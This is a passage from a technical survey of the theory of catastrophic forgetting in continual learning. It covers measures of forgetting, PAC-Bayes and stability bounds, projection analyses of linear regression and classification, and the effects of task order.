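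The gap to joint training avoids this problem, but a jointly trained model can do worse than one that adapts. If annotators in two countries label cyclists differently, a jointly trained detector has to compromise between their labels, while one that adapts to each country can be right in both. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) disputes the use of joint training as the standard of comparison and proposes average lifelong error instead, which is a model's real-time error averaged over its whole life. A task that takes up 90% of the time therefore gets 90% of the weight.

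Lifelong error is close to the quantities studied in online learning, where a learner repeatedly predicts, sees the right answer and updates. The standard measure is regret, the learner's total error minus that of the best fixed weights. Evron and colleagues warn against confusing regret with forgetting, and the two-weight model from the start shows why. Suppose it trains on its first task for 100 rounds and then on its second for 100 rounds. It makes a mistake only in the first round of each task, with a squared error of 1. The weights 1 and −1 would never have made a mistake, so regret is 2, or 0.01 per round. After training, the model has a squared error of 0.25 on the first task, which took up half the rounds, so forgetting by Evron and colleagues' formula is 0.125. With 1,000 rounds per task, regret per round falls to 0.001 while forgetting stays at 0.125, because regret counts only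 errors made during training and the first task never comes back.

### Measuring weights and predictions

Some theorists measure forgetting by a model's weights instead of its scores. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) define it as the average over old tasks of ‖wₖ − uᵢ‖² − ‖wᵢ − uᵢ‖², where uᵢ is the optimum for task i, and wᵢ and wₖ are the model's weights after learning tasks i and k. It measures how much the squared distance from each old task's optimum has grown since the model learned that task.

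Distance from the optimum is easier to analyse than loss, but weights closer to the optimum can have higher loss. Suppose the optimum for the first task in the two-weight model is (1, 0). The weights (1, −1) still solve that task perfectly at a squared distance of 1, while the weights (0.5, −0.5) get it wrong at a squared distance of only 0.5.

Cao and colleagues assume that the loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, and that the learner passes over each task's data once. Their sharper result requires strong convexity, which gives every task a single optimum and makes the loss rise at least quadratically around it. The bound then depends on q = 4(1 − γμ)ⁿ, where n is the number of examples per task, γ the step size and μ the minimum curvature. When q is below 1, the influence of earlier positions shrinks with each task. If γμ = 0.01, q falls below 1 at 138 examples per task.

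If the examples within a task do not conflict, then as n grows the bound approaches twice the average squared distance between the last task's optimum and the earlier tasks' optima. In that limit the model reaches the last optimum, so the true value is the average itself, and the bound is twice that, which is quite tight for a general bound. If the examples do conflict, another part of the bound grows in proportion to n and eventually dominates.

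Cao and colleagues also point out that a larger distance between two optima never lowers their bound, so it cannot reproduce earlier findings that forgetting sometimes peaks at intermediate similarity. The bound also assumes convex losses, which neural networks do not have, so the experiments on Split CIFAR-100 and Permuted MNIST could only check whether the predicted trends carry over. In these experiments, less data per task went with higher accuracy and better backward transfer.

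Scores have a different weakness, according to Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*. They mix the loss of old knowledge with any benefit that new learning brings to old tasks, and a model's behaviour can change without changing its score. Sanati and colleagues propose a test that needs no scores on old tasks. The learner generates imaginary observations from its own predictions and trains on them, and the experimenter averages the resulting predictions over many such runs. Since the imaginary data contains nothing that the learner did not already believe, the average should match the original prediction. They define the propensity to forget as

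Γₖ(t) = D(q, qₖ*),

where q is the learner's predicted distribution over future observations at time t, qₖ* is the average distribution after k imaginary updates, and D is a measure of the difference between two distributions. (Here k counts updates, not tasks.)

For example, a learner that predicts coin tosses using Bayes' rule and a uniform prior over the coin's bias gives heads a 2/3 chance after seeing three heads and one tail. An imaginary head would raise that to 5/7, and an imaginary tail would lower it to 4/7. Weighted by their chances, these average to 2/3. Another learner stores a single weight, converts it to a probability with the S-shaped logistic function and adjusts it by gradient descent. If it also starts at 2/3 and takes a step of size 1 on the imaginary toss, its predictions average about 0.660, so the update itself has shifted the average prediction.

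Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian learners never forget in this sense, even if their model of the world is wrong. The networks they trained did forget, even when the data distribution never changed, and forgetting rose sharply at task boundaries. Training was fastest at an intermediate level of forgetting, which suggests that a learner with limited capacity has to discard something to adapt.

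Under this definition, a learner can become less accurate on old data without forgetting. If a coin comes up heads 100 times and then tails 100 times, the Bayesian learner's probability for heads falls from 0.99 to 0.50. Someone who tested it again on the first 100 tosses would report heavy forgetting. By Sanati and colleagues' definition, it has forgotten nothing, because it has weighed all 200 tosses correctly on the assumption of one coin with a fixed bias. A learner that ignores all new data also has a propensity of zero, so the steady classifier scores well on this measure too. The measure's absolute values depend on the domain, which makes it hard to compare an image classifier with a game-playing agent, for example.

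*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) draws another distinction for generative models, which it describes as weighted mixtures of an old component and a new one. In mass forgetting, the weight on the old component falls to zero. In old-component drift, the old component keeps its weight but shifts away from the old data. The paper proves that maximum-likelihood training on new data alone causes mass forgetting even if both components were already exactly right. The model then never produces its old behaviour, although its old component still describes that behaviour exactly.

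### PAC-Bayes bounds

A network's loss on its training examples is usually lower than its expected loss on fresh ones, because training fits the network to the examples it sees. The difference is called the generalization gap. Any bound on Rᵢ has to account for this gap, whichever definition of forgetting one uses.

PAC-Bayes theory bounds the gap for a model with random weights. Before looking at the data, the researcher fixes a probability distribution P over weights, called the prior. Training produces another distribution Q, the posterior, which might be a Gaussian cloud around the trained weights. Each prediction uses weights drawn from Q. For losses between 0 and 1 and m independent training examples, a standard version of the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

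expected loss of Q ≤ training loss of Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m].

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. If both are Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, it is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². The bound therefore gets looser the further training moves the weights from the prior's centre.

With 10,000 examples, a training error of 2% and 95% confidence, a divergence of 100 gives a bound of 9.4% on the expected error. A divergence of 10,000 gives 73%. At about 20,000 the bound passes 100%, and researchers call it vacuous, a term they usually also apply to bounds no better than random guessing. Networks with millions of weights easily reach divergences this large.

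The theorem holds for every Q at once, so one can train a model by minimising the right-hand side. A good prior helps a lot because the posterior can then fit the data without moving far from the prior. In a sequence of tasks, the earlier tasks are an obvious source of a good prior.

*A PAC-Bayesian bound for Lifelong Learning* (Pentina and Lampert, 2013) assumes that all tasks are drawn independently from one fixed source and that the learner can revisit earlier data. Its theorem bounds the expected loss on a future task from that source. This is a result about transfer, and it does not limit how much learning a new task worsens performance on an old one.

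Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, addressed that damage directly. They use the posterior from the previous tasks as the prior for the next, so the divergence between the two measures how far training on the latest task has moved the model. They bound the loss on old tasks using this divergence and a term for the disagreement between the old and new tasks. The bound applies to any model and training algorithm, although the published version (2026) specifies methods that keep no old examples.

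Computing the bound requires test samples from the old tasks. Anyone who has those samples can measure forgetting directly, so the bound is of little use as a certificate. The theorem is more useful for showing which quantities a learner should keep small, and Friedman and Meir derived a training algorithm from it. They also proved oracle bounds, which involve quantities that nobody can observe, such as the loss of the best possible model. These bounds apply to a Gibbs posterior, a distribution that multiplies the prior probability of each setting of the weights by a factor that shrinks exponentially with that setting's training loss.

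In 2026 Friedman and Meir, in *PAC-Bayes bounds for cumulative loss in Continual Learning*, turned from forgetting to plasticity. Their cumulative loss adds up the expected loss on each task just after the model has learned it. Unlike regret, it measures the model after training on the task and subtracts nothing for the best fixed model. If Qᵢ is the posterior after task i and T is the number of tasks, then with high probability

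average cumulative loss ≤ (1/T) Σ [training loss of Qᵢ on task i + KL(Qᵢ‖Qᵢ₋₁)/λ] + C(λ, m, T).

Here λ is a constant the researcher sets, and C is a correction that depends on λ, the number of examples per task and the number of tasks. Every term in the sum uses only the current task's data, so the learner can compute the bound as it goes, without revisiting old tasks. The steady classifier would do badly by this measure, but a network that learned each task perfectly and forgot it soon after would do very well.

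Their oracle version covers the limit of unlimited data and tasks, where the average cumulative loss is at most the loss on the next task of either the best model for all earlier tasks or the best model for the preceding task alone, whichever is lower. This bound expresses the intuition that a new task is easy when the old solutions nearly work on it.

Friedman and Meir report non-vacuous bounds on several vision problems and tight oracle bounds on linear regression. The figures below give average error in percent over 120 tasks and come from Papernotes' *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Cumulative Loss in Continual Learning*, a machine-written summary of their paper. Variational inference, used in one row, trains the model by minimising the bound.

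| Benchmark | Method | Measured cumulative error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | Elastic weight consolidation | 1.0 | 10.6 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | Elastic weight consolidation | 34.4 | 47.9 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | Variational inference | 49.8 | 52.2 |
| Split ImageNet | Elastic weight consolidation | 33.5 | 40.1 |
| Split ImageNet | Replay | 55.7 | 62.5 |

The bound is tightest for variational inference on Split CIFAR-10, where the model learned almost nothing, and this is also the only vacuous bound in the experiments. On Split ImageNet, random guessing gives about 98% error, so an upper bound of 40.1% is informative. The same runs show that the definitions can rank methods differently on real networks. Replay forgot less than elastic weight consolidation, 2.8 points against 5.7, but its cumulative error was 22 points higher.

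A small test set would do about as well as the bound. If the experimenter set aside three examples from each of the 120 tasks and never trained on them, a textbook inequality would give a 95% guarantee with a margin of about 6.5 points, roughly the gap between 33.5 and 40.1. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) similarly describes the best current bounds for neural networks in general as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data. PAC-Bayes bounds make most sense when every labelled example has to go into training, or when someone wants to use the bound as the training objective.

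Comeau, Bazinet and colleagues (2025) take a different approach to computable guarantees in *Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning*. If a small subset of the training examples is enough to rebuild the trained model, the remaining examples behave much like a held-out test set, with a penalty for the number of subsets one could have chosen. Their method, Continual Pick-to-Learn, keeps representative examples of each task and uses them both to limit forgetting and to certify the model. Its bounds on expected loss are non-vacuous on standard benchmarks, but the learner must be allowed to store data.

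### Algorithmic stability

PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the final weights, while algorithmic stability describes how much the model a training procedure produces would change if one training example were replaced. A procedure is ε-uniformly stable if such a replacement changes the expected loss on any data point by at most ε. The generalization gap is then also at most ε. This is because a training example and a fresh example from the same task are interchangeable before training, so if swapping them barely affects the model, its loss on training examples cannot be much lower than its loss on fresh ones.

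Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2025), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, used stability to bound the generalization gap on an old task after training on later ones, for a particular kind of two-layer network. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, removed the restriction on architecture. They define forgetting as the rise in expected loss, averaged over the randomness in the data and the training, and split it for each old task i into three parts:

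Rᵢ(wₖ) − Rᵢ(wᵢ) = [Rᵢ(wₖ) − Lᵢ(wₖ)] + [Lᵢ(wₖ) − Lᵢ(wᵢ)] + [Lᵢ(wᵢ) − Rᵢ(wᵢ)].

The outer brackets are generalization gaps on the old task, measured at the end of the sequence and just after the model learned that task. The middle bracket is empirical forgetting, the rise in loss on the old training examples.

Suppose a model has a training loss of 0.1 and an expected loss of 0.3 just after learning a task, and these rise to 0.5 and 0.6 by the end of training. Forgetting is the rise in expected loss, 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. This equals the rise in training loss (0.4), plus the final gap between expected and training loss (0.1), minus the initial gap (0.2). The initial gap reduces forgetting because the model overfitted the task at first, so it had less performance on unseen data to lose than its training loss implied. Zheng and colleagues bound the size of each gap and add the bounds, so their theorem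 does not account for this reduction.

The analysis assumes that training takes N gradient steps per task on n examples, using one random example per step, and that the loss and its gradient change at limited rates as the weights move. If the loss is also convex and the step size c is constant and small enough, each gap is at most 2cG²N/n, where G is the steepest slope of the loss and N/n is the number of passes over the data. With c = 0.1, G = 1 and 50 passes, the bound is 10, which is too large to be useful for a classifier. If the step size instead shrinks as c/t within each task, ln(eN) replaces N, and the same values with 5,000 examples give a bound of about 0.0005. Later tasks do not weaken either bound on the old task's gap, because a small gradient step on a smooth convex loss never moves two settings of the weights further apart.

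For a non-convex loss, such as a neural network's, later training can magnify a small difference. Zheng and colleagues' upper bound on this magnification depends heavily on whether the step size resets at each new task. For the second of ten tasks, with 1,000 steps per task and cβ = 1, where β bounds how fast the gradient changes, the upper bound is about 3 × 10²⁷ if the step size returns to its initial value for each task and 5 if it keeps shrinking across tasks.

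When the magnification is too large, the theorem gives only a bound of N/n. The non-convex results assume a loss of at most 1, so this bound is vacuous after a single pass. The bound for a continually shrinking step size can be much better, but it requires finite values of G and β that hold for all possible weights, which deep networks generally don't have. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may be restrictive in practice.

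The bound on empirical forgetting does not require convexity. To a first approximation, a gradient step on a new task lowers the loss on an old one when the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions, and raises it when they conflict. Zheng and colleagues sum this alignment over all later steps and include a correction for curvature, which grows with every step if the step size is constant. The alignment depends on the whole course of training, and measuring it requires data from the old task, which could be used to measure the empirical forgetting directly. This part of the theorem therefore explains forgetting after it has happened but cannot predict it.

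Their experiments used AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-100 divided into ten tasks. With the number of training steps fixed, both generalization gaps shrank as the number of training examples per task rose from 500 to 4,500, which is consistent with the bounds. Alignment alone predicted forgetting poorly. With a constant step size, alignment was large and positive, particularly for the earliest tasks, yet the network generally forgot more than it did with a shrinking step size.

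When the step size kept shrinking across tasks, forgetting stayed close to zero, but accuracy was the lowest of the three schedules. With an initial step size of 0.1 and 3,550 steps per task, the formula for that schedule gives a step size of about 0.000003 at the start of the tenth task. The network forgot little because such small steps hardly changed its weights. Zheng and colleagues also tried Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, which alters any update that conflicts with stored examples of old tasks. It had the highest accuracy and the least forgetting under the other two schedules. When the step size kept shrinking across tasks, it was about as inaccurate as plain training, and neither forgot much.

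## Why a linear model forgets, and when it provably stops

For linear models, theorists can follow the weights exactly from one task to the next, which gives much sharper results than PAC-Bayes or stability bounds. But the analysis makes the strong assumptions that the model is overparameterized, the tasks are jointly realizable, and training on each task continues until its loss reaches zero. The theorems also bound the loss on old training examples, not on unseen ones. Under these assumptions, forgetting can be analyzed geometrically, and how much occurs depends heavily on the order of the tasks.

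### Training as projection

The rows of a matrix Xₜ hold the inputs of the task at step t, and yₜ holds the correct answers. Weights w fit the task if Xₜw = yₜ, and the set of all such weights is the task's solution set. In the two-weight model described at the start, this set is a line.

Gradient descent picks out one point of this set. With squared error, every gradient is a combination of the task's inputs, so training moves the weights only in the directions of those inputs. The solution set is perpendicular to all of these directions. The weights therefore travel straight towards it and stop at the nearest point:

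wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + Xₜ⁺(yₜ − Xₜwₜ₋₁),

where Xₜ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, the matrix that produces the smallest sufficient correction.

Now let w* be weights that solve all the tasks, choosing the smallest if there are several. Since yₜ = Xₜw*, Evron and colleagues could subtract w* from both sides in their 2022 paper and get

wₜ − w* = Pₜ(wₜ₋₁ − w*), with Pₜ = I − Xₜ⁺Xₜ.

Pₜ is a projection. It removes the part of the error wₜ₋₁ − w* that lies along the current task's inputs and leaves the rest alone. In the two-weight model, w* is (1, −1), and two rounds of training look like this:

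| Stage | Weights | Error w − w* | Squared length of error | Loss on task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Task 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Task 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Task 1 again | (1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Task 2 again | (0.75, −0.75) | (−0.25, 0.25) | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

A projection cannot lengthen a vector, so the error, meaning the distance from the model's weights to weights that solve both tasks, never grows. But the model still partly forgets task 1 when it first trains on task 2, even though that training reduces the error.

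Forgetting after k fits is the average of ‖Xₜ(wₖ − w*)‖² over the tasks seen so far. Evron and colleagues scale the inputs and w* so that neither has norm above 1. In the worst case, the loss on an old task is then the squared distance from the current weights to that task's solution set. To bound forgetting, one has to show that repeated projection brings the weights close to the solution sets of all the tasks seen so far, not only the latest.

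### Two tasks in alternation

For two tasks, this picture gives an exact formula. Suppose that the two solution sets are lines in a plane that cross at w* at an angle θ. After the first fit, the error lies along the first line and has length at most 1. Each later fit projects it onto the other line, which multiplies its length by cos θ. After k fits, its length is at most (cos θ)^(k−1). If k is even, the error lies along the second line, and its distance from the first is its length times sin θ. The latest task has zero loss, so averaging the squared distances over the two tasks gives

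worst-case forgetting = ½ (cos²θ)^(k−1) (1 − cos²θ).

In the two-weight model, the lines cross at 45° and the error after the first fit has length 1, so the forgetting matches the formula exactly. The table gives the formula's value for several angles.

| Angle between tasks | k = 2 | k = 20 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.00014 |
| 10° | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.00003 |
| 45° | 0.125 | 0.0000005 | about 0 |
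| 80° | 0.015 | about 0 | about 0 |

After one round, the tasks at 45° cause about eight times as much forgetting as the tasks at 10°. After ten rounds, the tasks at 10° cause more than ten thousand times as much as those at 45°. A small angle limits the damage that each fit does to the other task, but it also limits the progress towards w*. Whether similar tasks are worse for forgetting therefore depends, even in this model, on how often the tasks recur.

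The angle that causes the most forgetting shrinks as training goes on, from 45° at k = 2 to about 13° at k = 20 and about 4° at k = 200. Even at that angle, forgetting is about 1/(2ek), or 0.18/k, so it approaches zero for every pair of tasks.

The distance to w* has no such guarantee. When the lines are 1° apart, 94% of the squared distance remains after 200 fits, and smaller angles can make progress arbitrarily slow. Forgetting stays small anyway because the two lines nearly coincide, so weights on one are close to the other. Older work on repeated projections mostly bounded the distance to w*, so its bounds became useless in the worst case. Evron and colleagues measured the loss instead, which let them prove bounds that hold for all tasks.

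When tasks have many examples each, their inputs can meet at several angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in the first task's inputs and a direction in the second's. Each later one is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The formula then applies to the nonzero angle for which its value is largest.

Evron and colleagues also proved that a model trained on two tasks in turn forgets nothing, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle is 0° or 90°. At 90°, the correction for the new task does not affect predictions on the old one. At 0°, the old task has already set the weights correctly in the shared direction, so no correction is needed. Any angle in between causes forgetting for some labels.

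### An order that causes almost total forgetting

With more tasks and no restriction on their order, small changes from one task to the next can lead to nearly complete forgetting, even in a model with only two weights. Suppose the first 900 tasks have practically the same solution line, and the error lies along it with length 1. Each of the next 100 tasks turns the line by 0.9°, until the last is at right angles to the first. All the lines pass through w*, so the tasks are jointly realizable.

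Each turn is so slight that the projection barely shortens the error. After 100 turns, the error's squared length is still 0.976, but the error is now perpendicular to the solution line of the first 900 tasks. The model's average loss over all 1,000 tasks is about 0.93 out of a maximum of 1, even though no task differed much from the one before.

Evron and colleagues' general construction works the same way. Consecutive tasks are similar, so the error vector stays long, and most tasks lie close to the first and almost at right angles to the last. As k grows, worst-case forgetting approaches 1, falling short by at most order 1/√k. Forgetting under arbitrary task orders is therefore catastrophic in the strict sense, even though perfect weights exist and every task moves the model closer to them.

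### Cyclic orders

Many real data streams repeat. A pedestrian detector, for example, might train on morning, noon, evening and night images every day. When T tasks repeat in a cycle like this, forgetting fades, as the two upper bounds from 2022 showed. The bound that depends on d, the number of weights, is more exactly T²(d − r)/(2k), where r is the largest number of independent inputs in any task. Both bounds hold once the model has completed more than T cycles.

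The proof tracks how much each cycle shortens the error. After n complete cycles, the loss on the first task is at most the drop in the error's squared length over the next full cycle, and the loss on the mth task is at most m times that drop. The drops sum to at most 1, the squared length of the initial error. If the drops never increased from one cycle to the next, the drop after n cycles would be below 1/n, which would give forgetting of order T²/k.

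But the drops might be uneven. A general linear map that never lengthens vectors could rotate the error through d directions without shortening it, then shorten it a lot in one step. If training stopped just before that step, forgetting would be high, which is why one of the bounds depends on the number of weights.

A cycle of T projections cannot rotate a vector freely like this, because a projection shortens any vector it turns. In *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Cyclic Forgetting* (2023), Jeong, Kong and colleagues made this precise by working out the exact region of the complex plane that describes all possible products of T projections. They used the region's shape to bound the change from one cycle to the next. Their bound on forgetting after m cycles is of order T²/m, or T³/k after k = mT fits, and does not depend on the number of weights.

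The 2022 lower bound is of order T²/k, a factor of T below the upper bound of T³/k, so the dependence on k is settled for a fixed number of tasks. With ten tasks and 10,000 fits, ignoring constants, the older upper bound of T²/√k is 1, which is uninformative, while the newer one is 0.1 and the lower bound is 0.01.

These bounds cover the worst possible tasks. *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (Yu and Diakonikolas, 2026) showed how much better a cyclic order does when the tasks interfere less. If each task has one example, and the inputs and the initial error have length 1, the total squared error over all tasks after n cycles is at most (r − 1)c/n, where r is now the number of independent inputs in the whole collection and c is the sum of the squared correlations between pairs of inputs. With 100 tasks whose inputs all have pairwise correlations of 0.1, this bound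 is about a hundredth of the 2022 bound.

If all the inputs are perpendicular, c is zero, and if they are all parallel, r − 1 is zero. In both cases the model solves every task in one cycle, which extends the 0° and 90° rule from two tasks to any number of single-example tasks. A sharper version of the bound also depends on the order of the inputs.

Yu and Diakonikolas also bound how fast the error itself shrinks. For the two-weight model, their simplified bound guarantees that each cycle removes at least 37% of the squared distance to w*. The table above shows that each cycle actually removes 75%.

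### Random orders and an algorithm from 1937

The faster progress on random orders came from two older subjects. In 1937, Stefan Kaczmarz proposed solving a system of linear equations by taking one equation at a time and moving to the nearest point that satisfies it. For a linear model, a task with one example is one equation, so fitting it is exactly a Kaczmarz step. Fitting a task with many examples corresponds to a step of the block version, which solves several equations at once.

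Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks, updates the weights using the gradient of the loss on a small random sample of the data. Evron and colleagues proved in 2025 that fitting a whole task, which may take thousands of ordinary gradient steps, gives the same weights as a single SGD step on a modified loss. This loss is half the squared distance from the weights to the task's solution set. Its gradient points directly away from the nearest solution, so a step of size 1 against the gradient lands on that solution. A bound on SGD with step size 1 therefore gives a bound on forgetting.

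SGD theorists had long known how to bound the loss of the average of all the weights visited during training, but a continual learner normally keeps its last weights, as do most people who train networks. When tasks come in random order, the expected squared distance to a newly drawn task's solution set equals the expected drop in squared error when the model fits that task. The drops add up to at most 1, so their average over the first k + 1 steps is at most 1/(k + 1). This argument does not rule out a last drop much larger than the average.

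The table shows how the bound for the last weights improved when each task is drawn at random from the same collection, with repeats allowed. The final column gives the number of fits needed to bring the bound down to 0.01, ignoring constants and taking d − r to be a million, where r is the average number of independent inputs per task.

| Date | Bound on expected loss or forgetting | Fits needed for 0.01 |
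|---|---|---|
| 2022 | (d − r)/k | 100,000,000 |
| 2025, first result | 1/k^(1/4) | 100,000,000 |
| 2025, second result | 1/k^(1/2) | 10,000 |
| April 2026 | 1/k^(3/4) | about 460 |
| June 2026 | 1/k | 100 |

Evron and colleagues proved the 2022 bound, with a constant of 9, and already suspected that it need not depend on the number of weights. Their first result of 2025 removed that dependence but gave a much slower rate. Attia and others raised the exponent to 1/2 later that year. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*, raised it to 3/4 and showed that their approach could not go beyond about 0.753.

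Two months later, Dereziński and Dong (2026) proved in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* that the bound falls at the rate 1/k. This rate is the best possible for this learner, because pairs of nearly aligned tasks cause forgetting of order 1/k.

The proof bounds the effect of adding one more projection to a random sequence of k. The expected loss after k fits is proportional to how much one more fit would shorten the error, so a small effect means a small loss. A random sequence of k projections has the same distribution as a random sequence of k + 1 with any one left out, so the effect of an extra projection can be written as an average over the k + 1 possible omissions. The effects of these omissions add up to at most 3, whatever the projections are, so their average is at most 3/(k + 1).

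AI models found this proof. ChatGPT Pro first replied that the problem was open. Gemini Deep Think connected it to a branch of functional analysis and conjectured the key inequality, but supported it with a theorem that was not in the paper it cited. Dereziński and Dong passed Gemini's ideas to ChatGPT, which supplied an elementary proof.

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) gave a simpler proof in October and stated the consequence for forgetting directly. If R bounds the size of each task's inputs, expected forgetting after k random fits is at most 10R²‖w*‖²/k. Its definition of forgetting halves the squared error, so the constant is 20 on the scale of the 2022 paper. The bound applies to the average over random orders, and forgetting can exceed it for some orders.

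Fitting the 1,000 slowly turning tasks in their original order causes forgetting of 0.93. If the model instead fits 1,000 random draws from the same collection, its expected forgetting is at most 0.02.

Random draws repeat some tasks, so repetition might explain part of the reduction in forgetting. In 2025, Evron and colleagues isolated the effect of random order by studying random sequences in which each of T tasks appears exactly once. They proved that expected forgetting is at most of order 1/T^(1/4) and also of order (d − r)/T. Both bounds go to zero as T grows, so random order prevents catastrophic forgetting even when no task repeats.

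This result also affects how to interpret benchmarks. A sequence of tasks made by splitting a dataset at random resembles the favorable case in the theory, while the data from a car driving gradually from city into desert may be closer to the unfavorable one.

Cyclic order is sometimes better than random order, however. If 100 single-example tasks have perpendicular inputs, one cycle of 100 fits solves them all, while random draws with repeats take 519 fits on average to cover every task. Yu and Diakonikolas's bounds likewise explain why the cyclic Kaczmarz method is faster than the random one when the inputs are only weakly correlated, as they often are in image reconstruction. The worst-case advantage of random order comes from tasks that interfere strongly. In 2022, Evron and colleagues found that random order caused less forgetting in an experiment with 128 such tasks.

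### Linear classification

A classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary, preferably with some margin, rather than produce an exact number. This changes the shape of the solution set, but the projection argument mostly still applies.

*Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, where a single linear classifier can separate the classes in all the tasks. The margin set of a task contains all weights w with y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every example x in that task. This set is a region with flat sides, whereas the corresponding set in regression is a line or a plane.

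Training a classifier on separable data with the usual losses makes the weights grow forever, because larger weights always lower the loss. Evron and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on the squared distance from the previous task's weights. As the penalty strength λ goes to zero, the weights after each task point in the same direction as those found by starting from zero and projecting onto each task's margin set in turn.

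They measure forgetting on a task as the squared amount by which y(w·x) falls short of 1 on the task's worst example. If this value is below 1, the model still classifies every example in the task correctly.

Suppose the first task has one positive example, (1, 0), and the second has one positive example, (−0.8, 0.6). Projecting from zero onto the first margin set gives the weights (1, 0). Projecting onto the second set moves them to (−0.44, 1.08). The score on the first example is now −0.44, so the model gets it wrong, and forgetting on that task is 1.44², or 2.07. After a second round, the weights are about (0.08, 1.77). The model now classifies both examples correctly, and forgetting on the first task has fallen to 0.85.

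As in regression, training on a task never moves the weights further from the set of joint solutions. But when the order of tasks is arbitrary, forgetting can persist. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences in which the learner still forgets almost as much as possible after a very large number of tasks. When the tasks recur in a cyclic or random order, the learner approaches a joint solution at a geometric rate that depends on the tasks.

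In October 2026, Schliserman and Koren gave a bound without that dependence. In a random order, the expected average of half the squared distance to the earlier tasks' margin sets is at most 129‖w*‖² log²(ek)/k, where w* is the smallest joint solution. This rate is much better than the k^(−1/4) rate from 2025, but the constant is large, and relative to ‖w*‖² the bound is uninformative until k is about 34,000. Schliserman and Koren left open whether the logarithms are necessary.

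Regression and classification also differ in where the learner ends up. In regression, if weights that start at zero converge to a joint solution, it is the smallest one. In classification, each projection stops at the edge of a margin set, and the learner may end at a larger joint solution. Evron and colleagues proved that this solution is at most twice the size of the smallest. The distance between the boundary and the closest example is then at least half the best possible, which matters because wide margins tend to go with good performance on new data.

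The link between real training and projection is weaker here than in regression. For a fixed λ, the proof controls the direction of the weights only while the number of tasks is small compared with ln(1/λ)/ln ln(1/λ), which is about 7 for λ = 10⁻¹⁰ and about 42 for λ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The theorem describes an idealised limit, so a long sequence of tasks with any realistic penalty may behave differently. In deep networks the margin sets are no longer convex, and *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) reports catastrophic forgetting in a nonlinear model with only four parameters and two tasks.

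### Noise and conflicting tasks

All these guarantees require a joint solution w*, a point shared by every task's solution set. Without one, training can't be written as a projection of w − w*.

If two tasks have the same input (1, 0) but different answers, 0 and 1, their solution sets are parallel lines. Training on them in turn moves the first weight back and forth between 0 and 1. After every round the loss is 0 on the latest task and 1 on the other, so forgetting stays at 0.5 however long training continues. Joint training would set the weight to 0.5 and have an average loss of 0.25.

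Jeong and colleagues showed that, in general, weights trained on tasks in a cyclic order always settle into a repeating loop of T points, one for each task. The loop shrinks to a single point only if the tasks have a joint solution.

In a random order, the weights keep fluctuating. Schliserman and Koren's general theorem for SGD includes a noise term proportional to the step size and to σ², which measures how strongly the tasks pull the weights in different directions at the best compromise. When the tasks have a joint solution, σ² is zero and the term vanishes. Otherwise the term persists for any fixed step size, including a step size of 1, which corresponds to fitting each task completely.

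Smaller steps reduce this noise. If the two conflicting tasks arrive in random order, full steps always leave the first weight 0.5 away from the compromise. With a step size of 0.1, the typical distance falls to about 0.11. But each step moves the weight only a tenth of the way to the current task's answer, so the model gains stability but loses plasticity. Schliserman and Koren prove that with a step size chosen for the length of the sequence, the excess loss over the best compromise falls roughly as 1/k + σ/√k, up to logarithms.

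Noisy labels do not always create a conflict. A model with 1,000 weights can usually fit any labels on up to 1,000 examples. With 50 examples per task, the first 20 tasks would normally be jointly realizable even if the labels were random, and conflict would start at the 21st. The guarantee may be weak well before that, because fitting noise tends to require a very large w*, and the bound on forgetting grows with ‖w*‖².

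Some theorists allow noisy labels but restrict the inputs instead. Evron and colleagues noted in 2025 that such work assumes either that the input features are independent draws from one distribution or that the tasks' covariance matrices commute, which roughly means that their inputs vary along the same directions. The projection results need neither assumption. In *Last Iterate Convergence of Incremental Methods and Applications in Continual Learning*, Cai and Diakonikolas (2024) proved the first guarantees for the last weights when a learner cycles through tasks with general convex losses. Earlier results had covered only overparameterized linear models. Their learner takes a gradient step on each task or minimises the task's loss plus a penalty for changing the weights, so it need not fit any task completely.

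## Task similarity, network width and depth

Unlike a linear model, a neural network learns its own features, which are the quantities its inner layers compute from the input. Training on a new task can therefore change the features as well as the weights that combine them. Results for linear models carry over well only when the features barely change. Experiments on image classifiers gave theorists the first patterns to explain.

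### Which layers forget

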